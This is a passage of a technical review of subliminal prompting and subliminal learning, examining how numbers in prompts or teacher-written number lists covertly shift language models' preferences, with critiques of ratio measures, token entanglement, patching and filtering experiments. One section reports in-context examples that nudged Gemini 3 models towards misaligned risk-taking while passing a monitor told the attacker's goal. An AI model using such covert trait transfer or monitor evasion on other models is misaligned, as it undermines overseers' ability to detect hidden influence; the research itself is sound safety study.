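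None of these tests directly compares the sizes of the prompting and fine-tuning effects for the same animals in one model. Velmurugan suggests something close to this, which is to train students with several teachers and several random seeds, then measure how well each measure predicts transfer. Repeated runs would at least make it possible to tell a real failure from one due to chance.

### Comparing training with exposure in context

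*Covert Influence Between Language Models*, by Shah, Chooi and colleagues, compares a broader set of ways for one model to influence another: fine-tuning, on-policy distillation and exposure in context. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own replies and learns to match the teacher's next-token probabilities for them. With exposure in context, the student only reads the text and its weights stay fixed, as in subliminal prompting.

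To find the most influential text, the group scored each reply by how much more probable the teacher's system prompt makes it, averaged over its tokens:

score(p, r) = (1/n) Σₜ [log Pr(rₜ | p, s, r₍<t₎) − log Pr(rₜ | p, r₍<t₎)]

Here *p* is the request, *s* is the system prompt, and *r* is a reply of *n* tokens. A list of numbers gets a high score if the model is more likely to write it with an instruction to love cats, for example, than without that instruction.

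For fine-tuning, the group trained students on number lists from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using the 10,000 lists with the highest scores, the 10,000 with the lowest, or 10,000 chosen at random. The highest-scoring lists consistently produced more transfer than random ones, while the lowest-scoring lists produced almost none for most animals. Dogs and elephants, which had been counted as failures in earlier work, transferred with the selected lists.

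The on-policy experiments used a different trait, answering English questions in another language. The group removed the target language's tokens from the teacher's probabilities, so the student was never directly trained to produce them, and used 50 training prompts. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama teacher and a 3-billion-parameter Llama student, the student answered in Hindi 83% of the time after training on selected prompts and 44% after training on random ones. For Chinese, with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen teacher and a 7-billion-parameter student, the figures were 25% and 9%. The lowest-scoring prompts produced no transfer.

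In context, the group tested whether harmless-looking system prompts could change a model's choice between two options. Gemma 4 31B, a Google model, wrote 100 neutral prompts, and a second model removed any that seemed to favour either option. Gemma then chose between the options with each remaining prompt added to its instructions. The most effective prompts raised the share of runs in which it picked its less favoured option from 3% to 58%. The effect is big, but it comes from choosing the best of up to 100 prompts after testing them, much as Zur's group searched for the best number.

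Another test gave Gemini 3 models 10 or 20 question-and-answer examples that subtly favoured risk-taking. The examples had passed a check by a monitor that had been given the attacker's goal. The share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from almost zero in nearly all combinations of model and topic. For Gemini 3 Pro, the reported share was 4.6% with examples about risky sports and 11.8% with financial ones.

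These percentages can't show which route is stronger, because the traits, models and texts all differ. It is more useful here to compare what predicts the influence. Shah and colleagues also scored texts by how closely the model's internal activity while reading them resembled its activity when it expresses the trait openly. This score didn't reliably predict transfer for number lists, but it did for ordinary text, both in fine-tuning and in context. For the misalignment examples, it was more reliable than the probability-based score. They conclude that influence in context mostly comes from meaning, such as framing, word choice and emphasis, while number lists work through patterns that have no meaning to a human reader.

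If the same is true of a single number in a prompt, subliminal prompting and subliminal learning would be different effects. Shah and colleagues didn't test this, because their models read only ordinary language in context. But a number can have a meaning that an experimenter overlooks. A commenter on Zur and colleagues' forum post suggested that 747 might lead models to pick eagles because it is also an aeroplane. The commenter had also noticed that some models associate 121 with owls, although the effect was weak in a recent attempt. The association may come from an 1827 book about American birds, in which plate 121 shows a snowy owl. Many models have read the text behind an association like that, so the number should work in prompts for unrelated models too, whereas preferences carried by number lists mostly transfer only between models with the same starting weights.

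## How often does subliminal prompting work?

How often subliminal prompting works depends on what counts as success. In the largest test so far, Chauhan and Shah tried 56 animals on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta. With a well-chosen number in the system prompt, the model became more likely to name 52 of the 56 animals as its favourite, and more than ten times as likely to name 35 of them. By a second measure of the same effect, only 41 of the 56 animals showed an increase.

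The 56 animals came from seven groups, ranging from mammals to arachnids. Chauhan and Shah tested whether earlier work had shown only its best cases by checking whether owls, eagles, elephants and wolves, which they call the four original animals, responded unusually well. Four animals drawn at random from the 56 would look at least as extreme 21% of the time, so they found no sign of cherry-picking. However, a test on four animals could only have detected a large bias, and Zur and colleagues had reported on 18 animals, not four.

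### Ratio and lift

The first measure is the ratio

ρ = P(animal | "you love *n*") / P(animal | no system prompt)

where *n* is the number. The second is the absolute lift, which subtracts instead of dividing:

Δ = P(animal | "you love *n*") − P(animal | no system prompt)

Two invented animals show how far apart the measures can be.

| | Rare animal | Common animal |
|---|---|---|
| Probability without the number | 0.001% | 1% |
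| Probability with the number | 0.02% | 20% |
| Ratio | 20 | 20 |
| Lift, in percentage points | 0.019 | 19 |
| Expected mentions in 1,000 answers | 0.2 | 200 |

Both animals become 20 times as likely, but the common one now appears in one in five answers and the rare one in about one in 5,000.

Chauhan and Shah's ratios range from 499.9 for eagles to 0.1 for dogs, with hawks at 451.7, owls at 156.0, cats at 1.5 and dolphins at 0.9. An earlier write-up of the work, *The Owl Was Never in the Data* (Chauhan, 2025), gives hamsters a ratio of 3,363. Since no probability can exceed 100%, the model must have named hamsters less than 0.03% of the time to begin with, but the final rate could have been 0.1% or 90%. Chauhan describes the absolute changes as "far more modest" than the ratios suggest.

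The low figure for cats is surprising because subliminal prompting worked best for "cat" in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, where it rose from 1% to 90%. Which animals the prompting works for evidently depends on the model, so a success rate from one model may not carry over to another.

The two counts should match if both measures use the same number for each animal, because an animal's ratio is above 1 exactly when its lift is above 0. But Chauhan and Shah give 52 for the ratio and 41 for the lift, without explaining the gap. Perhaps they used the best number for the ratio and a different number, or an average, for the lift. If so, the drop from 52 to 41 reflects a less favourable choice of number and has nothing to do with ratios exaggerating small changes.

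Chauhan and Shah also argue against the ratio because it tends to be larger for rare animals. An animal's starting probability accounts for 70% of the variation in the logarithm of the ratio, partly because that probability is the ratio's denominator. The starting probability accounts for only 9% of the variation in the lift, and they conclude that the apparent bias towards rare animals is an artefact.

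That conclusion seems too strong. If a number added a fixed amount to an animal's logit, all rare animals would get about the same ratio, however rare they were. The paper acknowledges this, and also that the downward slope would then mean that rarer animals get a larger logit increase. The fitted slope (−0.545 on logarithmic scales) implies that if one animal is 100 times as rare as another without the numbers, it is only about eight times as rare with them. The same pattern would appear if talk of loving a number just made the model favor its usual answers less. Popular animals would become less likely and obscure ones more likely, with no special link between any number and any animal. The fall in the probability of dogs to a tenth of its starting value fits this explanation rather well.

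In an earlier write-up, Chauhan went further and called 78% of the effect a measurement artefact. The figure seems to come from a regression coefficient of −0.783, which isn't a share of the effect. The whole regression explained only 73% of the variation. The later paper leaves the claim out.

### Searching for the best number

For each animal, Chauhan and Shah report the largest ratio among the numbers they tested. Like Zur's group, they found candidates by telling the model to love the animal and seeing which numbers became more likely. This is a fair way to test token entanglement, which predicts that those numbers will also make the animal more likely. But reporting only the largest ratio biases the result upward. If a number with no real link to an animal is as likely to raise the animal's probability as to lower it, the best of ten such numbers will raise it 1,023 times out of 1,024,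 so a ratio above 1 is very weak evidence of a link.

Searching for the best number also inflates the effect. Suppose numbers shift an animal's odds up or down at random, typically by a factor of two, and the shifts follow a bell curve. The best of 1,000 numbers would then multiply the odds by about nine. The increase would be real, since the experimenter reads the probability directly from the model, but it would not be evidence that the number is special. *Was it owl a dream* suggests that something like this happened in the original work. In the data that Zur's group released, each animal's changes in number logits form a single hump, and the "entangled" numbers are just its right tail.

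Velmurugan avoided this problem by using all 1,110 number tokens in Llama 3.1. For each of 18 animals, he tested whether the numbers that an animal prompt makes likely are also the ones that make the animal likely. The average correlation was 0.109 in the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.085 in the 70-billion-parameter model. So the two-way link isn't confined to very small models, but a correlation of 0.109 accounts for only about 1% of the variation between numbers. A few pairs could still have strong links that an average over 1,110 numbers would hide. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) scored "You love [number]" prompts for sets of 30 traits. Measures based on these scores correlated only weakly with what students picked up in fine-tuning.

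Small effects from irrelevant text are also common well beyond numbers and animals. In *Model Hypnosis*, Boix-Adsera and Tessler (2026) found that many weak cues in a prompt, such as which animals appear in an irrelevant list, have nearly additive effects on the log-odds of an answer. By combining cues that push the same way, they reversed answers in many of their tests, which covered 16 open models and several leading reasoning models. In one case, changing only the animals in a list of ten moved Qwen2.5-14B from a 99.3% probability of answering 5 to a 99.3% probability of answering 7. They describe this as a compositional form of subliminal prompting. If nearly any stray text shifts nearly any answer a little, it is less surprising that a search through many numbers turns up one that makes "owl" a more likely answer.

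### Before and after instruction training

Only 1 of 20 animals had a ratio above 1 in the base version of Llama-3.2-1B, compared with 18 in the instruction-trained version. The count of 18 is generous because it must include elephants and cats (ratios of 1.9 and 1.5), which the paper's appendix lists among the animals that show no effect in either version. Leaving them out gives 16 of 20, the number in Chauhan's earlier write-up.

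If the numbers had no effect in the base version, small random shifts should still have put about half of the ratios above 1. If the animals were independent, the chance of at most one of the 20 ratios being above 1 would be about 1 in 50,000. The sentence about loving a number must therefore lower the probability of most animals in the base model, perhaps because a model with no training in conversation carries on writing about numbers. So the prompt mostly lowers the animals' probabilities in one version and mostly raises them in the other, and some of this difference may come from how each version handles any system prompt. It also matters which version supplied the numbers, since numbers chosen with the instruction-trained model would favour that model.

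Chauhan and Shah propose using the neutral prompt "the number is 087" to find out whether the difference comes from a mechanism for preferences or from a general ability to follow instructions. They call this the decisive next test and present their claim about instruction training as suggestive until someone runs it.

A null result on this test might not distinguish between the two readings, because "The number is 087" contains no instruction, and a model that responds only to instructions might ignore it too. An instruction with no preference in it, such as one to mention 087 in every answer, would be a better control.

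### Rewriting the number

If the effect depends on one specific token, it should disappear when the same number is written differently. The only direct test is in a Harvard class poster, *Mechanisms of Subliminal Learning*, by Boonbandansook, Chooi and colleagues. They first prompted a model to love an entangled number written in ordinary digits, which raised the probability of a favourite animal from 1% to 93%. They then rewrote the number in other numeral systems.

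| How the prompt writes the number | Probability of the animal | Increase in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary digits | 93% | 7.2 |
| Roman numerals | 75% | 5.7 |
| Chinese numerals | 71% | 5.5 |
| Thai numerals | 34% | 3.9 |

The last column is calculated from the poster's percentages, with 1% as the starting point. On this scale, even the Thai version keeps more than half of the original effect.

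This is hard to explain if the effect depends on a single token. XXIII shares no token with 23, so it should have no effect if the only cause is the overlap between the output vectors of "23" and "cat". The single-token account could still hold if the model's layers identify XXIII as the number 23 and so make the model more likely to write "23". But the layers would then be an essential part of the mechanism, and the animal might be linked to the model's representation of the number, however the number is written in the prompt.

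A learned association, such as the one between 747 and flight, could also survive translation. Chauhan and Shah's appendix gives 747 as the number for eagles, which had one of their highest ratios. That association would probably weaken in Roman numerals, because people don't write "Boeing 747" that way.

The poster is weak evidence for any of this. The students don't name the animal, the number or the model, or say how many pairs they tried, and in the heading they write only that the effect "sometimes persists" after translation. They also don't give results for other numbers written in the same scripts. If telling that model it loves any number raised the animal's probability, the effect would persist after translation whichever number was used.

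### A chain of six models

In *Thought Virus*, Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) did compare their chosen numbers with random ones. They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the same model as Zur's group. For each of ten animals, they tried all 1,000 three-digit numbers and kept the ten that raised the animal's logit most. They then linked six copies of the model in a chain, with each copy passing a message to the next, and put the number only in the first copy's system prompt. Afterwards they asked every copy for its favourite animal, with its messages still in context, and collected 200 answers from each in 20 separate conversations. They excluded conversations in which the animal's name came up (under 1%).

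In the first copy, the ten chosen numbers made "lion" an average of 427 times as frequent as in a model that had seen no conversation. The strongest number made it 1,386 times as frequent. By the sixth copy, these figures had fallen to 3.1 and 9.4 times.

Conversations about random numbers also made lions more frequent. In the first copy, lions were only 20.2 times as frequent with the chosen numbers as with random ones, so a random number must have multiplied the baseline frequency by about 21. On a logarithmic scale, roughly half of the average effect came from talking fondly about any number. Chauhan and Shah did not control for this, so an unknown part of their ratios could have the same cause.

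The next table shows how the number-specific part of the effect weakened along the chain for four of the ten animals. Each figure is the average for the ten chosen numbers divided by the average for ten random ones.

| Position in the chain | Lion | Chimpanzee | Penguin | Elephant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.2 | 217.3 | 3.4 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 6.7 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 5.0 | 3.8 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 3.3 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
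| 5 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.2 |

Most of the loss came at the first handover, where the number moved from the system prompt into an ordinary message. In the first three copies, the chosen numbers beat the random ones by a statistically significant margin in all but one combination of animal and position. By the sixth copy, they did so for only three of the ten animals. Sending replies back up the chain made no real difference.

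This test is better than a simple search. The experimenters searched for the numbers in one setting and tested them in another, with free-flowing conversation and different wording. A number that scored well only because of a fluke of the original prompt would probably have lost its advantage.

The probabilities behind these ratios are small too. A 1,386-fold increase is possible only if the model named lions less than about 0.07% of the time beforehand. So even with the strongest number, the sixth copy named them in fewer than 0.7% of its answers. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the target animals were often too improbable to detect reliably in 200 answers, and Weckbecker and colleagues reported only log-probabilities for that model.

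Zur's group also named lions as one of three animals for which both methods failed, while the other study reported a 1,386-fold increase for lions on the same model. The two results are compatible if Zur's group required the animal to become a likely answer, or if the search through all 1,000 numbers found better ones than the animal prompt had suggested. But because the studies can classify the same animal differently, comparing their lists of successes is unreliable.

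Weckbecker and colleagues also tested for an effect on truthfulness, using multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions and a chain of three copies of a model. They chose ten numbers associated with high accuracy and ten associated with low accuracy. The two groups averaged 71.8% and 70.8% in the first copy, and 74.2% and 73.8% in the third. These differences of 1.0 and 0.4 percentage points were statistically significant but tiny. Having the conversation at all mattered more than the choice of number, since the same model scored 78.7% with a neutral system prompt and no conversation.

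## Where in the model does the prompting effect arise?

Zur and colleagues attribute the link between an animal and a number to the unembedding layer. But a number in a prompt passes through all the other layers first, so the link could come from the unembedding layer's fixed output vectors, from what the earlier layers do with the number, or from both. Velmurugan has done the most to separate these possibilities, by running the same tests on the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1.

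### Four kinds of link

The four things that "entanglement" between an animal and a number can mean each have their own measure in these tests.

| Kind of link | Measure | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities vary together | Correlation between how likely an animal prompt makes each number and how likely each number makes the animal | 0.109 | 0.085 |
| Output vectors align | Correlation between the cosine of the two rows and the number's effect on the animal | 0.188 | 0.108 |
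| Hidden state reveals the answer | Correlation between an early reading of the animal's score and the number's final effect, averaged over depth | 0.259 | 0.269 |
| Hidden state controls the answer | How closely the animal's score follows a state copied from another prompt, averaged over depth | 0.254 | 0.540 |

A model can have the internal structure associated with a behaviour without showing that behaviour. Chauhan and Shah's base model had almost the same output vectors as the instruction-trained version but hardly any prompting effect. They conclude that the overlap between output vectors is necessary but not sufficient, though comparing two models that both have the overlap can't show that it is necessary. In *Subliminal Transfer of Positional Biases in Language Models*, Phi-3-medium, a Microsoft model, had a clear and steerable internal representation of a bias towards certain answer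 letters, but the letters it chose didn't show that bias.

### Do the probabilities move together?

For each animal *a*, Velmurugan computes

r(a) = corrₙ [log P(n | "you love a"), log P(a | "you love n")]

across all 1,110 numbers *n*, then averages over the 18 animals. A rise in logits that all numbers share makes no difference to this correlation, because it only compares numbers with one another.

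That makes it a useful check on an objection raised in the forum post that reanalysed data from Zur's group. According to this objection, picking the numbers with the largest increases only selects the upper tail of a shift common to all numbers.

The shape of the distribution can't settle this. Overlap between random output vectors would also produce a single hump with a tail, because the cosines between random vectors follow a bell curve. The two-way correlation allows a better test, which is whether the numbers in the tail also stand out in a different measurement. They do, but only slightly. If both sets of scores follow bell curves, the number with the highest score under an animal prompt is about 3.3 standard deviations above average. With a correlation of 0.109, its expected effect in the other direction is only about 0.36 standard deviations above average. That effect would be larger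 than a randomly chosen number's about 60% of the time.

Even 0.109 may overstate the link between particular numbers and particular animals. Some numbers could be likely after any animal prompt, and some could make a model more likely to name any of these 18 animals. If these are often the same numbers, the correlation will be positive even if no number is tied to a particular animal. Velmurugan's main comparison corrects for this in the vector measure but not in the two-way correlation. The search that Zur and colleagues describe has a similar weakness, because it selects the number with the highest probability after the owl prompt, and the same number might also rank first after an eagle prompt.

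### How much do the output vectors explain?

If telling a model to love a number only pushes its final hidden state along that number's row, then the number's effect on "owl" should correlate strongly with the overlap between the two rows. Velmurugan found correlations of 0.188 in the 8B model and 0.108 in the 70B model, which means that overlap accounts for roughly 3.5% and 1.2% of the variation in effect between numbers. Sampling noise can't explain the low correlations, because the probabilities come directly from the softmax.

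The measure has flaws that could lower the correlation. When an animal's name takes several tokens, the measure averages the output vectors of all of them but scores only the first token. It also uses cosines, which ignore the lengths of the output vectors, even though logits depend on those lengths. I expect these flaws to weaken a strong correlation somewhat, but not reduce it to 0.1.

Part of the correlation also isn't specific to the animal. When Velmurugan subtracted the average correlation for the other 17 animals' vectors, 0.155 remained in the 8B model but only 0.046 in the 70B model. So in the 70B model, more than half of an already weak correlation would appear with the wrong animal's vector.

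Velmurugan argues that the vectors can't be the whole explanation, partly because they predict less in the larger model while the two-way link persists. The decline in the vectors' predictive power is clear, since the vector correlation fell for 14 of the 18 animals and the 95% interval for the average change runs from −0.127 to −0.035. It is less certain that the two-way link persists. If the two-way correlation had fallen in the same proportion as the vector measure, it would have changed by about −0.046, which is within the 95% interval for its change (−0.056 to +0.009). The small size of the correlations is better evidence against a purely vector-based account than the difference between the models is.

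The average could again hide a few strong pairs, and the same measure came close to predicting fine-tuning outcomes for 16 animals. One could test a particular pair with the edit Madl used to eliminate a favourite digit that students had picked up in training. This would mean removing the overlap between the rows for "owl" and 087 in a Llama model, then checking whether a prompt about 087 still makes the model favour owls.

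### Reading the answer partway through

The logit lens is a way to read a hidden state before the model has finished. It treats the state after some intermediate layer as though it were the final one and computes an animal's score from it:

q(a) = u_a · N(h)

Here *h* is the hidden state, *N* is the rescaling the model normally applies before the unembedding matrix, and u_a is the animal's row of that matrix.

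Velmurugan applied this at the position where the model is about to name an animal. In both models, the correlation between the early reading and the number's final effect reached half its final value almost three-quarters of the way through the layers. At the position of the number in the system prompt, the reading showed almost nothing at any depth (the averages were 0.051 and 0.036). So neither model seems to turn 087 into something like "owl" as soon as it processes the number, at least not in a form that can be read with the output matrix.

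The forum post tested the reverse direction, from animals to numbers, in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Its author told the model to love an animal, tracked the logits of that animal and of the five numbers supposedly most entangled with it through the layers, and compared them with a run without that instruction. Across ten animals, the gap between the two runs grew through the layers with an average slope of 0.18 for the animals but only 0.03 for the numbers. The author described the number logits as basically flat and came to suspect that entangled tokens have nothing to do with subliminal learning.

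Flat number logits are only weak evidence against a small overlap between the output vectors of animals and numbers. If that overlap is the only link, a number's logit should rise by only a fraction of the rise in the animal's logit. With a cosine of 0.05 and rows of equal length, the expected slope would be 0.009, which is even flatter than the post's. The result does count against a large overlap, such as the 0.3 in the earlier toy model, which would give a slope of 0.054.

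The choice of numbers is also a problem. The author took them from data released by Zur's group, assuming that the same tokens are entangled in the one- and eight-billion-parameter models. If that's wrong, many of the 50 pairs may never have been entangled in the model under test. The author did the whole analysis in one night for an application to a research programme, and doesn't consider it conclusive. The point about picking extremes is more valuable, because it holds however the logits behave in a small model.

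### Activation patching

The logit lens can miss information that a hidden state holds in a form the lens can't decode, and it can't show whether the model uses the information it detects. Activation patching changes the hidden state and measures the effect on the answer. *PatchLens* (2026), a project to explain such techniques to non-experts, describes this as the difference between reading a model's internal state and intervening on it.

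*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates the method with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The experimenter runs the Louvre prompt and saves the model's activations, then runs the Colosseum prompt but replaces one activation with its saved counterpart. If the answer shifts from Rome towards Paris, that activation carries information about the landmark. Repeating this across layers and positions shows where the information is at each stage.

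Velmurugan uses two prompts that differ only in the number the model is told to love. One number is the donor and the other is the recipient.

1. Run the donor prompt to a chosen depth and save the hidden state at the last position, just before the animal's name.
2. Run the recipient prompt to the same depth.
3. Replace the recipient's hidden state at the last position with the saved one, leaving every other position alone.
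4. Run the remaining layers and record the animal's score, which is its logit minus the average logit of the other 17 animals.

The experiment covered 128 pairs of three-digit numbers, with each number serving as donor and as recipient. For each animal and depth, Velmurugan fitted the equation

z_patched = α + β z_donor + γ z_recipient + ε

where z_donor and z_recipient are the scores from the two ordinary runs, α is a constant and ε is the error. If the score follows the donor's number completely, β is 1 and γ is 0. If the swap makes no difference, β is 0 and γ is 1.

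| Share of layers completed before the swap | Donor coefficient β, 8B | Donor coefficient β, 70B |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.001 | 0.007 |
| 50% | 0.038 | 0.773 |
| 75% | 0.592 | 0.938 |
| About 90% | 0.780 | 0.948 |
| About 97% | 0.974 | 0.984 |

Suppose "owl" scores 2 with the donor's number and −1 with the recipient's, and α is zero. After a swap at half depth, the score would be about −0.9 in the 8B model, barely changed from the recipient's, and about 1.4 in the 70B model, most of the way to the donor's.

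The coefficient has to approach 1 near the end in any model, because after the last layer only the state at that position determines the next token, so the informative part is when it rises. In the 8B model, most of the number's influence arrives at the answer position in the second half of the layers. In the 70B model, most of it arrives between a quarter and half of the way through. Before then, the influence must be at earlier positions in the prompt, and attention, which lets one position take in information from others, brings it across. The models also differ at the same number of layers from the end. With eight layers left, the coefficient was 0.592 in the 8B model and 0.948 in the 70B model.

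At half depth, the 70B model's hidden state therefore already strongly influences the answer, although the logit lens detects little of this influence there. The later layers must convert the state's contents into a preference among animals. This is good evidence that the layers between the prompt and the unembedding matrix produce a substantial part of the prompting effect.

Velmurugan's controls make a technical error unlikely. Copying a state back into its own run changed nothing, and mismatching the donors with their scores brought the coefficient close to zero. The first version of the analysis failed the mismatch check because the two sides of its equation shared a term, so Velmurugan replaced it with the equation above before comparing the two models.

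Patching doesn't establish what the copied state contains, though. The swap replaces the whole vector, so the state at half depth could hold a leaning towards owls or only the number. If it holds only the number, overlap between output vectors could still lead the model to output "owl" at the last step. The result also doesn't identify the layer where the link originated because, as Heimersheim and Nanda point out, a patched component has already received everything that earlier layers computed in the donor run. They distinguish between showing that an activation is sufficient to produce a behaviour and showing that it is necessary, and Velmurugan doesn't claim to have shown necessity.

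Patching is also limited because both prompts tell the model to love a number. It can trace only the difference between one number and another, so it misses any boost from talking fondly about numbers in general. Weckbecker and colleagues found that this boost was large for lions.

Patching also shows a resemblance to subliminal learning. When Nief and colleagues patched activations from the first half of a fine-tuned student's layers into a model without the trait, this reproduced the trait at many positions but not at the last one before the answer. In subliminal learning too, then, attention apparently has to carry the signal to that last position. I think this is weak evidence of a shared mechanism, because almost anything that appears earlier in a prompt has to reach the answer in the same way.

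### When a number is several tokens

All these Llama measurements rely on each number having its own row in the unembedding matrix. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model Zur and colleagues name, only single-digit numbers have their own rows.

Qwen2.5 produces one token per digit, so "087" is three tokens and "23" is two. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2024) states that the model uses the original Qwen tokeniser (the program that cuts text into tokens), which splits numbers into single digits according to the *Qwen Technical Report* (Bai, Bai and colleagues, 2023). *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) confirms that Qwen2.5 splits numbers this way.

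This is a serious problem for their account as written. They describe searching the model's vocabulary for the "numeric token" with the highest probability and finding "087", but Qwen2.5's vocabulary contains no such token. The number may have come from a different model. The group's released code uses models with one and eight billion parameters, and neither size is among the seven open-model sizes listed in the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report*. Llama 3 models come in both sizes and have a token for "087".

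The prompting result could still be sound, because "You love the number 23" can raise the probability of "cat" in Qwen2.5 however 23 was chosen. But overlap between the rows for "23" and "cat" can't explain it, because there is no row for "23". The rows for "2" and "3" might each overlap with the row for "cat". If so, 32 should work about as well as 23, which would be easy to check. Otherwise, the layers must combine the digits into a representation of the whole number, and the effect on "cat" must depend on that representation. This would fit the class poster in which an entangled number kept much of its effect when written in Roman numerals.

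Velmurugan looked for the two-way link in two small models that also split numbers, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B. The probability of a whole number is then the probability of its first digit, times that of the second given the first, and so on, so the log-probabilities add up:

S(y | x) = Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | x, y₍<ᵢ₎)

For the three-digit strings from 000 to 999, the average correlation between the two directions was −0.050 in the smaller model and −0.048 in the larger one. Scoring only the first digit gave 0.024 and 0.021. Neither method reproduced the positive link found in Llama.

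Velmurugan did find a positive link after pooling strings of one, two and three digits and dividing each score by the number of tokens, but the link was spurious. Suppose the first digit of any number has a log-probability of −12, because a number is a strange answer to a question about animals, and each further digit has −2, because digits often follow digits.

| String | Total score | Average per token |
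|---|---|---|
| 0 | −12 | −12 |
| 08 | −14 | −7 |
| 087 | −16 | −5.3 |

Longer strings have lower totals but higher averages. If longer numbers in a prompt also make the animals more likely, averaging creates a positive correlation that has nothing to do with which number is in the prompt. The pooled correlations follow this pattern. They were −0.098 and −0.162 with totals, and +0.097 and +0.233 with averages. When Velmurugan compared only numbers of the same length, the correlations were negative again, at −0.049 and −0.032.

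The two Qwen3 models differ from Llama in size and training as well as in how they split numbers, so the tokeniser may not be why they lack the link. Even so, the pattern across model families counts somewhat against a shared mechanism. The weak two-way link appears in Llama 3.1, in which Nief and colleagues found no subliminal learning. It does not appear in the two Qwen3 models, which are close relatives of Qwen2.5, a model in which Nief and colleagues did find subliminal learning.

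## Do entangled tokens carry the trait during fine-tuning?

If entangled tokens carry a preference from teacher to student, the teacher should write them unusually often, and a student trained without them should not pick up the preference. Zur and colleagues found fairly good evidence for the first prediction. The second seems to be false for animal preferences, although later experiments show that links between tokens can pass on other kinds of preferences.

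### Are entangled numbers more common in the teacher's lists?

Zur and colleagues analysed the number lists that Cloud's group had generated with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has a separate dataset for each animal. For each animal, they calculated a frequency ratio by dividing how often its entangled numbers appear in its own dataset by how often they appear in the other animals' datasets. For example, if 087 made up 0.15% of the numbers in the owl lists and 0.10% elsewhere, its ratio would be 1.5. For most animals, the entangled numbers were significantly more common in the animal's own lists than chance would predict.

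They also checked how often each animal's entangled numbers appeared in every dataset, and could often identify which animal a teacher loved from these frequencies alone. This failed for some animals, such as the elephant. Subliminal learning also tended to have limited success for the animals where it failed, which fits the group's suggestion that transfer needs a strongly entangled token.

This is a better test than it might seem, because the group found the entangled numbers by asking about favourite animals, then counted them in lists where no animal comes up. *Was it owl a dream* found that most of the measured change was a rise in logits shared by all numbers, but such a rise couldn't produce this result. A reader of that forum post proposed a simpler link, that 087 spells "OWL" in digits. The author replied that most entangled tokens have no such resemblance to their animal's name.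 One of the dolphin's, for example, was 3.

The enrichment shows only that the teacher's preference affects how often some numbers appear in its lists. Zur and colleagues conclude that it "confirms that entangled tokens carry the signal", but any system prompt that changes the hidden state will make some numbers more common, and the student may learn the preference from something else in the lists. The enrichment also doesn't show that output vectors overlap, because Qwen2.5 has no single token for 087 and therefore no single output vector for it.

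The elephant's entangled numbers didn't identify its dataset, yet Shah and colleagues later transferred a preference for elephants through Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct lists by selecting those that the teacher's prompt made most probable. The selected lists must have contained a signal that a student could learn. Either the counts of a few entangled numbers didn't capture it, or it was too weak in the unselected data for either method to pick up.

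### What happens without improbable tokens?

Zur and colleagues next tried to block the transfer. They reasoned that entangled tokens usually have low probabilities, so a teacher that never writes improbable tokens should pass on less of its preference. They tested two sampling methods with a preference for owls in GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model. Top-p sampling restricts the teacher to the most likely tokens that together cover a chosen share of the total probability, while threshold sampling restricts it to tokens above a fixed probability. With a threshold of 5%, the student's rate of naming owls fell from 60% to about 28%.

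That is a big drop, but if improbable entangled tokens were the only carrier, the rate should have fallen to its level before training. The filtered lists still produced about half of the original rise in log-odds if the untrained model named owls 10% of the time, and nearly three-quarters if it named them 1% of the time. *Was it owl a dream* says subliminal learning no longer works under this kind of filter, which is too strong, because the student still names owls in more than a quarter of its answers.

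To explain the remainder, Zur and colleagues suggest that some entangled tokens may be more probable than they expected, or that other mechanisms may contribute. The first explanation is quite plausible. When a model is about to answer "owl", every number is improbable, and 087 is merely more probable than most other numbers. In a list of numbers, the only alternatives to 087 are other numbers, so it might well pass the threshold. If so, the filter was a poor test of entanglement, because it left some of the suspected carriers in the data.

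The filter probably also removed a lot of other information. At most 20 tokens can each have a probability of 5% or more. If GPT-4.1 nano has a token for every three-digit number, as Llama 3.1 does, the filter excludes at least 980 of the 1,000 or so candidates at each step, whether or not they are linked to owls. The fall to 28% is therefore weak evidence that entangled tokens contributed. To isolate their role, an experiment would have to remove the entangled numbers but keep equally improbable ones that aren't entangled.

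Having the teacher always output its most probable token is the strictest possible filter. In Nief and colleagues' experiments, a preference for cats transferred best from a teacher that did this.

### Shuffling the numbers

An earlier experiment by Cloud's group is hard to reconcile with a simple version of the hypothesis. They shuffled the numbers in the teachers' lists, first within each reply and then across all the replies for the same animal. They moved whole numbers, so "12, 43, 55" could become "43, 55, 12" but not "21, 34, 55". Every number was as frequent as before, but transfer fell drastically. The group concluded that most of the effect depends on sequences and not on specific numbers.

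If a student only had to learn that 087 is more common than usual, the order of the numbers shouldn't matter. A shuffled owl dataset has as many 087s as the original, and on Zur's account each one should slightly raise the probability of "owl".

A defender of entanglement could argue that shuffling numbers across replies hides the effect of entangled tokens. Teachers often continue a pattern in the request or stay within its range, and shuffling breaks that connection. The student then has to unlearn its habit of following the request, and the large weight changes this requires might outweigh a small shift towards owls. A commenter on Zur and colleagues' post suggested that entangled tokens and sequence effects work together. Neither idea explains why the order of numbers *within* a reply should matter much, unless the link between a number and an animal depends on the text before it.

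### Divergence tokens

Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues tested the role of entangled tokens more directly in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (2025). According to Blank and colleagues, the trait still transferred when Schrodi's group trained only on tokens that weren't entangled with it. It also transferred when the teacher always wrote its most probable token, so transfer doesn't need the statistical leakage that comes from random sampling. The group traced the transfer to divergence tokens, the positions at which teachers with different traits would predict different next tokens.

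An example shows how a small change in probability can produce one. In *The Balloon Effect* (2026), a lion-loving Qwen3-4B teacher received the numbers 351, 543 and 470 and continued with 612, 735 and 648. Suppose a snail-loving teacher gets the same request. Qwen3 writes one digit at a time. The probabilities below are invented.

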